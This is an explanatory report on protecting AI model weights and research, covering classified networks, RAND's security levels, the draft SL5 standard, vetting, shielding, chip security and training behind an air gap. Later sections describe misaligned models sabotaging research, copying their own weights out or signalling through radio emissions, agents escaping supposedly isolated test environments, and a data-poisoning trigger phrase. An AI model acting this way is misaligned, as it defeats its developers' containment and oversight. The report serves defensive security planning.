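Training a model on classified data also prevents it from moving to a less classified network, so a developer could not take a model trained on Secret reports back to its ordinary offices to study or improve it. The Air Force wants to build models at lower classifications and have them "securely elevated to higher networks", according to a statement that GovConWire quotes.

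### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing training AI models on classified data. A defence official told the magazine that AI companies would train military versions of their models on this data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that these versions would be separate from the companies' other models. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the magazine's warning that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models.

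The training would take place in accredited data centres, each holding a copy of the model and the classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon intended to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the trained models performed. Earlier contracts had covered commercially available data and older image-recognition models.

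The published details establish who owns the data but not who may use the finished model. The plan's usefulness depends on that access, since very few people might be allowed to use a model trained on all the data. The May agreements are for deploying models, so they do not show that training has begun. OpenAI's February agreement already places cleared company staff inside the classified environment, which removes one practical obstacle.

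### What users give up

The AI models available to an isolated user depend on the kind of isolation. A classified cloud region can host the same commercial models as a public one, while a standalone machine can run only models small enough for the hardware on site.

| | Public cloud | Classified cloud region | Standalone system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | The newest, often on the day of release | Commercial models that a supplier has agreed to install | Mostly open-weight models |
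| Computing capacity | Shared among many customers | Dedicated to government, and fixed until somebody adds machines | The machines on site |
| Outside tools | Web search, email, agents that act on other websites | Data and tools on the classified network | Local files and programs |
| Changing the model | A setting | A controlled transfer and review | The same, often with a disc |

The clearest figure for how far models on classified networks lag behind public ones is from 2024, when Microsoft's isolated version of GPT-4 went live nearly 14 months after the model's public release, although that version may have included later improvements. The current delay is unknown because Michael mentioned only "newer versions" of ChatGPT in September 2026. Precision Federal, a contractor that builds smaller installations, expects customers to live with their choice of model and hardware for months (*On-prem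 LLM deployment for air-gapped federal environments*, 2026).

Standalone systems also run weaker models, because the leading AI companies do not offer their strongest ones for download. SharpByte's design uses a model of 13 to 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, more than the memory of many single accelerators. Engineers can round each weight to half a byte, which cuts the total to 35 gigabytes but makes the model somewhat less accurate. ExecutiveBiz reports that users of a portable device from BigBear.ai can choose cloud models if they have a connection, and are otherwise limited to the models stored on the device.

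Fixed capacity is expensive because demand varies. Suppose 10,000 analysts each ask 20 questions a day, and each answer is 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) long. The system then generates 200 million tokens a day, an average of about 2,300 per second over 24 hours. If all the questions arrive during an eight-hour working day, and peak demand is three times the average for those hours, the system must be able to generate about 21,000 tokens per second, and on average it uses only 11 per cent of that capacity. A classified cloud cannot sell the idle time to customers in other time zones, as a public cloud can.

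One anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official was describing GenAI.mil, which is unclassified, and complained that it could not connect to other programs or to an inbox and did not allow the official to build agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Yet the task force that runs GenAI.mil was already teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. Much of the lost time on government systems therefore probably comes from missing features and permissions, which the Pentagon could add on a classified network without connecting it to the internet. *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models* (Galpin-Swan, 2026) similarly argues that a model installed alone disappoints users, because public clouds provide tools around their models that somebody has to rebuild on the disconnected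 network. Galpin-Swan's company sells that work, and he gives no measurements.

Web access is the one feature that an isolated network cannot add, but its absence also reduces the risk of leaks. WIRED reported in October 2026 that a contractor's personal AI agent had worked for two months on an internet-connected Pentagon system and appeared to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. The contractor's employer, Accenture, says that independent investigators found the allegations without merit. An agent on a properly isolated network could still mistakenly try to send passwords to an outside website, but it would have no direct route out.

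## What would it take to protect an AI developer's models to this level?

Putting a copy of a model on a classified network protects only that copy. A developer that wants to keep its weights from a foreign intelligence service has to protect every machine that holds them, starting with the ones that train the model. RAND (2024) studied how much protection this takes. It sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level to stop each group:

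| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each group can do everything that the weaker ones can, so a company at SL4 should also be able to stop a criminal gang.

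To set the levels, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. They listed 38 methods of stealing weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and military takeover. Experts then rated from 1 to 5 how likely each group of attackers was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company. RAND assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it defends against. Eight of the 38 methods were probably beyond the first three groups but feasible for states.

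The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and they are least certain for the most capable attackers. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers but disagreed about what states can do, especially about intercepting stray signals and stockpiling undisclosed software flaws. RAND thinks the scores may understate the threat because most state operations never become public.

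A low score can also mislead, because it describes one attempt. If an operation has a 5 per cent chance of success and a state tries 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64 per cent.

Estimates of a break-in's cost have a similar weakness. A web browser flaw might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state service that already has one can use it against several targets for little extra money.

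### Why stolen weights cannot be recalled

A developer cannot make stolen weights useless, whereas an organisation that loses a cipher key can protect future messages by issuing a new one. The thief can copy the model and run it on their own computers without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off or see how it is used. In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

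A thief who steals a model's weights avoids most of the work of building the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, GPT-4's training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also needs computers and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but he may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

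A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who holds the weights can undo that training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*. Newer models eventually overtake the stolen one, which offers some protection but doesn't reduce the harm the stolen model can do.

### The draft standard and its adversary

RAND's levels describe how strong a defence should be. The draft SL5 standard (version 0.1), published by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026, begins to turn the highest level into building and purchasing requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier, whose technical contributors include security engineers from AI companies and government specialists. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of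 deciding to do so.

The draft deals mainly with measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new hardware features. It adds stricter instructions to some of the security controls in a US government catalogue. A company that met every requirement in version 0.1 would still fall short of SL5, because it would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards, including those for Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's level for Secret cloud services.

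The adversary is the strongest in RAND's scheme. The draft describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They spend years on one target, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that their state has built up over decades. A state probably wouldn't have spent that much to steal a model that cost $200 million to train, but it might to steal one that could speed up all its later research.

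The authors have that kind of model in mind. Their main intended user is a company approaching fully automated AI research, in which models design and run the experiments that lead to the next model. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. They also argue that such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. In 2024 RAND assumed that customers would need to reach leading models over the internet, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. If the most valuable model mostly serves the company's own researchers instead, an air gap becomes much more practical.

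The draft also has a wider scope than RAND's study, which looked only at theft of the weights. It covers research, software, and the data that go into and come out of a model, and it aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart argued in 2025 that sabotage would be a reason for strong security even if China caught up with American developers. If two countries were close to automating AI research, each would have a strong incentive to damage the other's models, and a company that lost a few weeks might never recover its position. Her argument depends on research speeding up as sharply as she expects. If progress were slower, a delay of several weeks would be harmful but probably not decisive.

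### A working day inside the network

The SL5 Network is used to develop, train and internally use the protected models, and it has no connection to outside networks. It can join several sites over encrypted links. Every machine and terminal on it must be in a Red Zone, a room built to rules based on those for SCIFs. A Black Zone is an area with no network path to protected information. "Red" and "Black" here describe rooms rather than cables.

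The network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the machines that work directly with the weights. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly.

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco wants to test a new training method. Under the draft, her work would run roughly like this:

1. She enters a Red Zone office through a pair of interlocking doors, which stop anyone from slipping in behind her. She cannot bring a phone.
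2. At her terminal, she asks a protected model to design an experiment. The model runs in an enclave at a data centre, and hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave.
3. The model writes the code. The experiment runs outside the enclave in a confined environment with few privileges, so the code does not need a full human review first.
4. The experiment works, and she wants to use the method to train the main model. Staff have to test the new code and sign it cryptographically before the enclave will run it.
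5. She needs more data from the internet. The data wait in a physically separate staging area while software screens them for hidden attacks. People then review whatever the software flags, or a sample of it.

Separating the third and fourth steps lets the company try ideas quickly outside the enclave while keeping untested code away from the weights. Researchers who study how a model works internally would probably lose the most. They need direct access to the weights, so they must work in the enclave, where the draft forbids writing and running code interactively. They often work by trying something, looking at the result and trying again, and testing and signing each attempt would slow them considerably.

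The screening in the last step is unreliable. The paper acknowledges that no existing method can dependably detect data that a skilled adversary has designed to corrupt a model, and it requires companies to fund research on the problem.

### How the draft compares with government practice

| Measure | Usual US government practice | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Secure room | SCIF built to ICD 705, preferably without windows | Applicable parts of ICD 705, with no windows unless safety codes require them and interlocking doors at every entrance |
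| Approval of the room | Accrediting official at an intelligence agency | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |
| TEMPEST | Countermeasures where a specialist calls for them | Countermeasures in every Red Zone, plus shielded racks for enclave machines that process protected models |
| Protected distribution system (PDS) | For readable classified traffic outside suitably controlled areas | For all enclave traffic that leaves the Red Zone, even if encrypted |
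| Encryption between sites | A Type 1 encryptor or two commercial layers | At least two encryptors in a row, from different suppliers |
| Background form | SF-86, which government investigators check | "Private SF-86", which the company checks against sources it may lawfully use |
| Sensitivity levels for jobs | Three for national security positions | Five, covering every position in the company |
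| Two-person integrity | A few actions, such as handling Top Secret keys | At all times in Red Zones, with two people also approving critical operations on weights |

The draft is stricter than government practice in several physical measures. It requires a PDS, the hardened or alarmed conduit that governments use for unencrypted traffic, even when the traffic is encrypted. This makes some sense against this adversary, who could otherwise record encrypted traffic for years and wait for a flaw in the encryptors. But nobody can run inspected conduit from a data centre in one state to an office in another. The draft's summary mentions conduit only for nearby connections, while the detailed rule covers all enclave traffic. Taken literally, the rule could prevent the San Francisco researcher from using a distant model, depending on whether the model's answer still counts as enclave traffic once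 it enters the wider network.

Another example is the draft's figure for shielded racks, 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, which NSA 94-106 sets for power filters rather than enclosures. A manufacturer who followed the draft would have to build a much heavier rack than NSA 94-106 requires.

The encryptors are harder to rank because using two suppliers adds protection, but each device needs only a commercial validation, FIPS 140-3 at Level 3 or above, which the authors consider a lower standard than the NSA's Type 1 certification. They write that Type 1 equipment may be preferable if the government cooperates, but have not decided whether the commercial validation is enough for SL5.

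A private company is less able than a government to approve rooms and vet people. Unlike an outside official, a company's chief security officer faces pressure to accredit a room, because refusing could delay his own employer's work. The authors list as an open question whether self-accreditation provides meaningful assurance.

### Five levels of staff

The draft gives every job a Sensitivity Level, or SenL, according to how close it brings someone to the weights and to critical equipment:

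| Level | Main obligations |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Standard nondisclosure agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Notice of travel, and approval of critical operations by two people |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights, including restrictions after they leave the company |

Each level adds to the obligations of the one below. From SenL-4 upwards, the company also interviews the employee and people who can vouch for her. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and monitoring continues in between. The eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* sets only three levels for US national security positions. The draft has five, but its lowest levels cover ordinary corporate jobs, so the higher number does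 not make it stricter.

The rule on entering Red Zones is hard to reconcile with these levels. Every terminal on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, and only SenL-5 staff may enter unescorted, so an engineer at SenL-4 needs a SenL-5 colleague with her whenever she uses one. If an office had 200 researchers below SenL-5 and each SenL-5 escort could accompany five of them, it would need 40 escorts. Raising all the researchers to SenL-5 would avoid this, but the top level would then no longer be reserved for the few people who look after the weights.

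For the most dangerous operations, the draft replaces trust in one person with approval by two, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. It suggests enforcing this by splitting knowledge of a cryptographic key. In the simplest version, software takes the key *K*, chooses a random number *A* of the same length, and calculates

*B* = *K* XOR *A*,

where XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. One custodian receives *A* and the other *B*. Together they can recover the key, because *A* XOR *B* = *K*. Either part alone is just a random number, compatible with every possible key. The two parts have to come together inside protected hardware, or the first person to see the complete key could copy it.

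This protects the weights from one corrupt custodian, but a state with years to prepare could recruit two. A company is also less able than a government to find out whether an applicant works for a foreign intelligence service. It cannot search intelligence files, and an applicant who lies on its form does not face the criminal penalties for lying on the SF-86. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor staff.

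Using the government's clearance system would solve some of these problems, but Thiergart considered it too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many non-citizens in technical jobs that would be hard to fill with Americans. She wanted new forms of vetting that could accommodate non-citizens. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. This may be its most serious weakness, because RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a major risk, and a shielded room doesn't protect against people the company lets in.

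The task force appears to have revised its approach to vetting since March. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is dated March 2026, "updated June 4, 2026", and is still numbered version 0.1. In the same online copy, *Personnel Screening* (SL5 Task Force) no longer mentions a "Private SF-86" and describes two options still under development. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whom to trust, which would provide the strongest assurance but might need new legislation. The other is the SenL system, which a company could run by itself. The wording may not be final, because the copy is on a private web address rather than the task force's own site.

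The revised page also applies the vetting requirement to people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, who would be a much smaller group than everyone who enters a Red Zone. That could solve the escort problem, but the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, in the same copy, still requires SenL-5 for unescorted entry to any Red Zone.

### Ideas are harder to contain than files

A rival may not need a model's weights if it can learn how the developer improved the model, for example through a cheaper way to train it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applied the method of RAND's earlier study to this kind of knowledge. It identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain such knowledge and defined five insight security levels, again matched to five groups of attackers.

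A company can keep its weights, which are a large file, in a few places, but an insight is spread across code, documents, messages, test results and the memories of everyone who worked on it. A short conversation or a glance at a screen may be enough to pass it on. Suppose the essential idea fits into 1,000 bytes of code and the weights take up two terabytes, or 2 billion times as much. An outbound channel that would take ten years to leak the weights would leak the idea in about 0.16 seconds.

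The difference affects which protections are worth buying. Soundproof walls do little to protect weights, because a trillion numbers are too many to read aloud, but they matter a great deal where researchers discuss their methods. Partly for this reason, Thiergart and colleagues let companies choose which parts of the SCIF rules to apply. A company worried only about stolen weights and keys needs fewer of them than one that also wants to protect its research methods.

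Staff also change jobs, and a researcher who moves to a competitor still remembers which experiments worked, even after the company has taken back her laptop and cancelled her account. A contract can forbid her to use that knowledge, but a violation is hard to prove when the competitor might have had the same idea independently.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the main defence. The company divides its research into areas and tells each person only what their job requires. The first two levels mostly extend normal business security and need-to-know practices. The third adds formal classification of insights, separate network segments and controls against insiders. The fourth and fifth may require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could take years to prepare or need government help.

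Thiergart warned in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation common in US government programmes would slow AI research prohibitively. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, which they cannot do if they don't know the other projects exist. A company could limit the damage by compartmentalising only its few most valuable methods. But it would have to identify them early, because it cannot restrict an idea to ten people after 300 have heard it. The RAND framework does not specify which insights deserve protection and leaves companies to weigh the value of each one against the burden of protecting it.

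Stolen insights are harder to use than stolen weights, because a thief cannot run them and still needs the computing power, data and skilled staff to train a model. They therefore help a well-equipped rival far more than a criminal gang.

### How close developers are

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have introduced some SL4 measures, and that others were well behind. She stressed that none of this was public. Her estimate came from working with the companies rather than from an audit, but she had little reason to overstate their security.

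Anthropic's claims at the time were consistent with it. In May 2025 the company tightened security for its model Claude Opus 4 and said the new controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which corresponds roughly to SL3. Both accounts are too old to establish where any company stands in late 2026.

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated page from the task force's parent organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, states that the best current practices at leading developers fall short of SL5. It adds that, without a change of course, AI research will probably be automated before anyone reaches that level. The task force has an interest in making its work seem urgent, but the hardware and buildings in its draft take years to obtain, so it is hard to see how a developer could have met the standard within months of its publication. According to MATS, a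 research training programme, the task force is building mock SL5 data centres with leading developers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

Many developers' safety frameworks tie a model's capabilities to a level of security that the company promises to provide, but a promise is not evidence that the controls work. The company may also use its own scale, so its "level 3" may not match RAND's. The most informative part of a framework is often the list of attackers that the company does not claim to stop. If that list includes states that target the company specifically, its security is below SL4, however many controls it has. A failed attempt by an outside team to steal the weights would be better evidence of security, provided the team had time and skill similar to the attacker's.

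### When the model is the insider

In all these levels, the attacker is a person or an organisation. The draft also lists misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as a threat. Such a model might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights to an outside computer. In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems from test environments that people had thought were isolated.

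Version 0.1 contains no measures specific to misaligned models. The SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model*, in the copy marked as updated in June, still leaves them to later revisions. The task force argues that the defences against states largely cover the threat from misaligned models too. This holds for the network's outer boundary, since an air gap and a limit on outgoing data work the same way whoever is trying to send the weights out. The shielded racks also help against both threats, because the task force thinks an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying a machine's radio emissions.

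The overlap is weaker inside the network. A company can interview an employee's former colleagues, limit her access and send her home at night, but the protected model is supposed to work continuously on the company's most sensitive research. In the draft's main use case, the model also writes large amounts of code that runs before anyone has fully reviewed it. Running that code in confined environments limits what a bad program can reach, but it doesn't show whether the research results can be trusted, because a model could subtly spoil experiments without sending anything across the boundary.

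In a 2025 talk, Thiergart called for developers to treat their models as a new kind of insider and to build strong containment around them. She thought containment could stop a model from immediately copying itself elsewhere or taking over the data centre, which would give people time to find a better solution. She did not expect it to hold a superintelligent system indefinitely.

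## Could a frontier model be trained behind an air gap?

Once a training run is under way, it needs very little from outside, because the accelerators spend weeks working through data already on site and don't need an internet connection. NVIDIA illustrates what its newest hardware can do with a model of 10 trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens in a month. At four bytes per token, the text for that run would take up 400 terabytes, which would fit on 14 drives of 30 terabytes each. A data diode running at 10 billion bits per second could deliver it in under four days.

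Supporting a training run requires far more contact with the outside than the run itself. Contractors install power and cooling equipment, technicians replace broken parts, and researchers want new data and better code. Some models also learn by practising on websites and other online services, which staff would have to copy into the isolated network first.

### Getting the heat out

The construction rules for SCIFs suit offices and modest server rooms, but an AI data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts. NVIDIA's reference design covers sites from 100 megawatts to about a gigawatt. If a rack of 72 accelerators draws 200 kilowatts, 100 megawatts can power 500 racks, or 36,000 accelerators. Nearly all that power becomes heat, which has to leave through the shield.

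The heat that a coolant removes each second is

heat = density × specific heat × volume per second × rise in temperature.

If the coolant warms by 10°C, removing 100 megawatts of heat takes about 8,300 cubic metres of air per second, or 2.4 cubic metres of water. Air moving at 5 metres per second would need about 1,700 square metres of intake openings and the same area of exhaust openings, all filled with honeycomb panels to block radio waves. Water moving at 2 metres per second needs pipes with a total cross-section of 1.2 square metres each way. NVIDIA's latest racks have no fans in their compute trays and use water supplied at 45°C. Liquid cooling has therefore made a large shielded hall much more practical, although builders must still stop signals from escaping along the pipes.

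A hall 200 metres long, 100 wide and 10 high would need 46,000 square metres of shielding across its walls, floor and ceiling. Under the usual NSA specification, with one test point for every 17 square metres and 13 measurements at each, testers would take more than 35,000 readings, not counting those at doors and joints.

Shielding each rack instead avoids a metal box of that size. A factory can build and test the racks, the dense links between each rack's 72 accelerators stay inside the shield, and glass fibre can connect the racks without weakening it. But each of the 500 racks needs its own sealed door, power filters and pipe fittings. NVIDIA designed its trays so that technicians can replace one while the rest of the rack keeps working. In a shielded rack, they would have to open the door while the other machines are still processing the weights. If 3 per cent of the accelerators failed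 each year, this would happen about three times a day. The operator could pause the rack each time or rely on some shielding around the room. Thiergart and colleagues require both rack and room shielding for machines that process protected models.

Nobody outside the industry can say how much shielding these machines need. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the AI policy think tank IAPS that drew on 21 experts, describes today's AI hardware as probably poorly defended against eavesdropping on its emissions. It also says independent researchers have trouble studying the problem because the designs are secret.

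Power lines could also leak information. Accelerators in a large training run all compute at once and then exchange results at once, so the site's power demand swings by megawatts. Someone measuring the supply line outside the site could detect these swings, but they would not reveal the weights. Malware could also vary the load deliberately to send data out, which might leak a key but would be far too slow for the weights. NVIDIA builds energy storage into its racks to protect the grid from these swings, and this storage would also blur such a signal.

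NVIDIA's design also conflicts with an air gap because it needs an outside connection to turn signals from the electricity company into automatic changes in the workload. An isolated site could use a data diode that only lets signals in, post an operator by a telephone or install more batteries. Each would lose some of the benefit of coordinating power across the site, which NVIDIA says allows up to 30 per cent more accelerators on the same supply.

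### Traffic that nobody inspects

Ordinary data-centre security concentrates on traffic entering and leaving the building, and an air gap removes most of that traffic. In a training cluster, however, the vast majority of traffic moves between the accelerators. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only for training. It found that the standards assume inspection points that do not exist in the links between accelerators.

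NVIDIA's figures show why such points are hard to add. The four accelerators in one tray can exchange 14.4 terabytes, or about 115 trillion bits, per second. The tray also contains a separate processor for networking and security, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as able to detect threats while the system runs. This processor handles up to 800 billion bits per second, so it could examine less than 1 per cent of that traffic even if it all passed through the processor. Encrypting the links, as the SL5 draft requires, protects them from taps but also makes them harder to monitor. A defender therefore has to treat the cluster as one large machine and control what enters it, because an intruder who gets in may meet few further barriers.

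The management controllers are a good place for that intruder to start. These are small separate computers, usually one per server, that let administrators restart the server or replace its firmware (the built-in software that starts the hardware) even when the main processor is off. The controllers share their own network, and someone who takes it over could spread from one server to the whole cluster, at a level below the software that normally looks for intruders. Lava Labs' list of the ten main risks to AI data centres, reported by SecurityWeek, ranks an insecure management network fourth. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating the management network and giving it the strictest protection on the site. An air-gapped site would also have to refuse equipment makers the remote access they may want for maintenance.

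Checkpoints need similar care. A long training run regularly saves copies of the model's weights so that it can restart after a failure, and these copies are portable enough to steal. Someone who altered a checkpoint could also corrupt the run without touching an accelerator, because the run would load the altered weights when it next restarted.

Isolation doesn't make it easier to decide what to do about a suspected intruder. If an accelerator costs $3 an hour, stopping 36,000 of them costs about $108,000 an hour, or $18 million for a week's investigation. A manager facing that bill has a strong reason to explain away a weak warning, so the company should decide before the run who may stop it and on what evidence. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft open for public comment, looks for security gaps at AI data centers.

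### What the chips must do for themselves

Weights can stay encrypted in storage and on a cable, but an accelerator has to decrypt them to calculate with them. It normally takes its instructions from a host, an ordinary processor that runs the operating system. An intruder who controls the host may be able to read everything in the accelerator's memory. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want accelerators in a Weight Enclave to protect the weights even from their own host:

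| Requirement | Attack it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| Root of trust: a secret key built in at the factory, with which the chip proves its identity and settings | A fake or altered accelerator joins the run |
| Memory that the accelerator itself closes to the host | An intruder on the host reads the weights |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Somebody taps a cable inside the data centre |
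| Tamper protection for the processor and its memory | Somebody opens the chip and probes it |
| Signed code, down to the individual operations | An intruder runs a program that copies the weights |

The draft compares these requirements with NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Blackwell relies on security features in the host processor to protect its memory and check its code, and it was not designed to withstand physical attacks.

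Signed code could still leak the weights. A host might be allowed to order an accelerator to copy a block of memory, add two blocks or send out a result. Each operation is harmless by itself, but in the right order they could extract the weights piece by piece. The draft found no protection against this in current products and suggests two remedies. The firmware could accept only an approved sequence of operations, as a research design called Ascend-CC does. Or engineers could merge many small operations into a few large programs and check that none of them, alone or together, can leak data. Nobody yet knows whether either remedy would work for all the tasks in an enclave.

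NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin, is now in full production and closes part of the gap. It encrypts data between accelerators, between accelerators and host processors, and on the way to other devices. It can also prove, without contacting NVIDIA over the internet, that its hardware and software match approved versions. An isolated site needs this check to work offline.

The host remains a concern because NVIDIA puts the processors and accelerators of a whole rack into a single trusted domain, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to be a separate domain. If the processor's protection fails, the weights may still be exposed. NVIDIA presents these features as protection against other customers and the cloud company's infrastructure. That is much easier than protecting against a state that has stolen a rack and has a laboratory to examine it in.

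Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reach a similar judgement about this kind of technology in general in *AI Security Priorities*. They write that it was not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries, and that most work on it concerns running finished models rather than training them. They cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states will take between 18 months and four years to develop. Counting from publication in July 2026, that means between early 2028 and mid-2030, so it could easily miss the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Chip makers also have to include such features before they finalise a design, and a buyer has little influence when only a few companies sell suitable accelerators.

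Physical security can partly make up for weak security in the chip itself, because nobody can probe an accelerator without entering the enclave, where two people must always be present. But guards can't help with a chip that was altered before delivery or one that leaves for repair. The draft requires companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them and to inspect critical hardware, for example with X-rays. IAPS extends the concern to cables, cooling and power equipment, some of which comes from China. The safest way to handle failed parts is to destroy them on site, though this means giving up refunds and the manufacturer's diagnosis.

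### Data from strangers

Most training data comes from people the developer has never met. An attacker could publish thousands of web pages in which a rare phrase always appears beside subtly faulty code. A model trained on those pages might write faulty code whenever the phrase appeared in its input. The air gap would stop the model from sending information to the attacker, but the attacker may only want to sabotage the developer's work.

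The draft therefore treats such material as malicious code. Software in its staging area screens images, audio and configuration files as well as text, and people check some or all of what the software flags.

The volume of data makes human checking difficult. If the average document is 1,000 tokens long, 100 trillion tokens make 100 billion documents. Software that flagged one in 10,000 would send 10 million to the reviewers. At a minute each, one person would need more than 80 years of full-time work to check them. Flagging one in a million would cut this to ten months, but would make it easier for a careful attacker to avoid detection. Reviewers may also miss the attack, since each page could look like ordinary bad code.

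No detector is yet reliable against a skilled adversary. To limit the damage, the draft requires companies to keep samples of the attacks they find and record which version of the detector screened which data. They can then rescan old data when the detector improves. If a rescan finds poison in data already used to train a finished model, they may have to repeat an expensive training run.

A developer could use less outside data by having its own models write training text, but those models were trained on outside data and might pass on what they learned from it. Choosing sources with a known history would help more, but the resulting dataset would be smaller and less varied. An air gap does little to solve this problem, because a connected developer using the same data faces it too.

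### Two sites and a courier

Each Weight Enclave must fit in one facility, so a company whose training run needs more power than one site can supply has to split the run. NVIDIA's projection suggests that many runs would fit. The company expects 16,000 Rubin accelerators to train a model with 10 trillion weights in a month, compared with 64,000 Blackwell accelerators. The Rubin accelerators would fill about 222 racks, less than half of the 100-megawatt hall described above. The projection comes from the company selling the hardware, and developers have usually used such gains to train larger models, but the one-facility rule would still allow a very large run.

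Suppose a company does need two. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and they combine the changes so that both copies learn from everything. At two bytes per weight, one set of changes takes up

10,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 20 terabytes.

Ordinary training would exchange these changes after every step. If a step takes ten seconds, the sites need a link carrying 16 trillion bits per second in each direction. Because the draft forbids such a link between enclaves, the changes would have to travel on encrypted drives. A daily exchange might run like this:

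1. Staff at each site write 20 terabytes to encrypted drives. At 5 gigabytes per second, this takes about 1.1 hours.
2. Two people sign out the drives and take them to the other site, which takes six hours including the checks at both ends.
3. Staff there verify the signatures and read the data, which takes another 1.1 hours.

The whole exchange takes a little over eight hours, so it fits into a day. But with only one exchange a day, the two copies would drift apart for 8,640 ten-second steps before anyone combined the results. Averaging two models that have moved in different directions can produce a model worse than either. The sites would also have to either stop training for a third of each day or keep training and receive changes that are already eight hours old.

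Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several sites may prove infeasible under this rule. They mention a daily exchange only as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Reinforcement learning suits a daily exchange better than ordinary training does, because the model spends much of the time producing attempts, which each site can do alone. The attempts would come from a model up to a day out of date, which may or may not matter.

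Carrying drives by courier reintroduces a risk that the air gap was supposed to reduce. Encryption protects the data on a lost drive if the key travels separately. But if an attacker has corrupted one site, that site's changes will still arrive with a valid signature, and the second site will merge the corrupted changes into its own copy.

### Would research slow to a crawl?

The ban on interactive coding inside an enclave makes even small fixes slow. When a training run fails at night, an engineer at an ordinary company can connect from home and try several fixes within the hour. At an isolated site, the engineer has to travel in, find a colleague to accompany her and get each fix tested and signed, while thousands of accelerators may sit idle. A rival without these rules can try more changes in the same time, and small improvements build on one another. A company that falls six months behind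 might lose its customers and best staff, and the weights it protected would then have little value.

The opposing case is that little research needs direct access to the weights, so most experiments can run outside the enclave under looser rules. If models do the research, they can run these experiments around the clock without needing clearance or travelling to the site. The draft even suggests that the protected model could write only a general plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. Fewer people would then need access, and the slow procedures would apply to only a small part of the work.

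How well this works depends on what happens to that small part. Take a project of 100 days, of which 90 are for work outside the enclave and ten for work inside it. Suppose isolation makes the work inside five times slower, and automation makes the work outside ten times faster:

| | Outside the enclave | Inside the enclave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers, no isolation | 90 days | 10 days | 100 days |
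| Human researchers, isolation | 90 days | 50 days | 140 days |
| Automated research, no isolation | 9 days | 10 days | 19 days |
| Automated research, isolation | 9 days | 50 days | 59 days |

In an example with invented but reasonable numbers, automating research makes an isolated company much faster than before but slower relative to its competitor. The isolated company takes 1.4 times as long as the competitor when people do the research, and about three times as long when models do. Testing and signing, which were a minor delay before automation, then take up most of the project.

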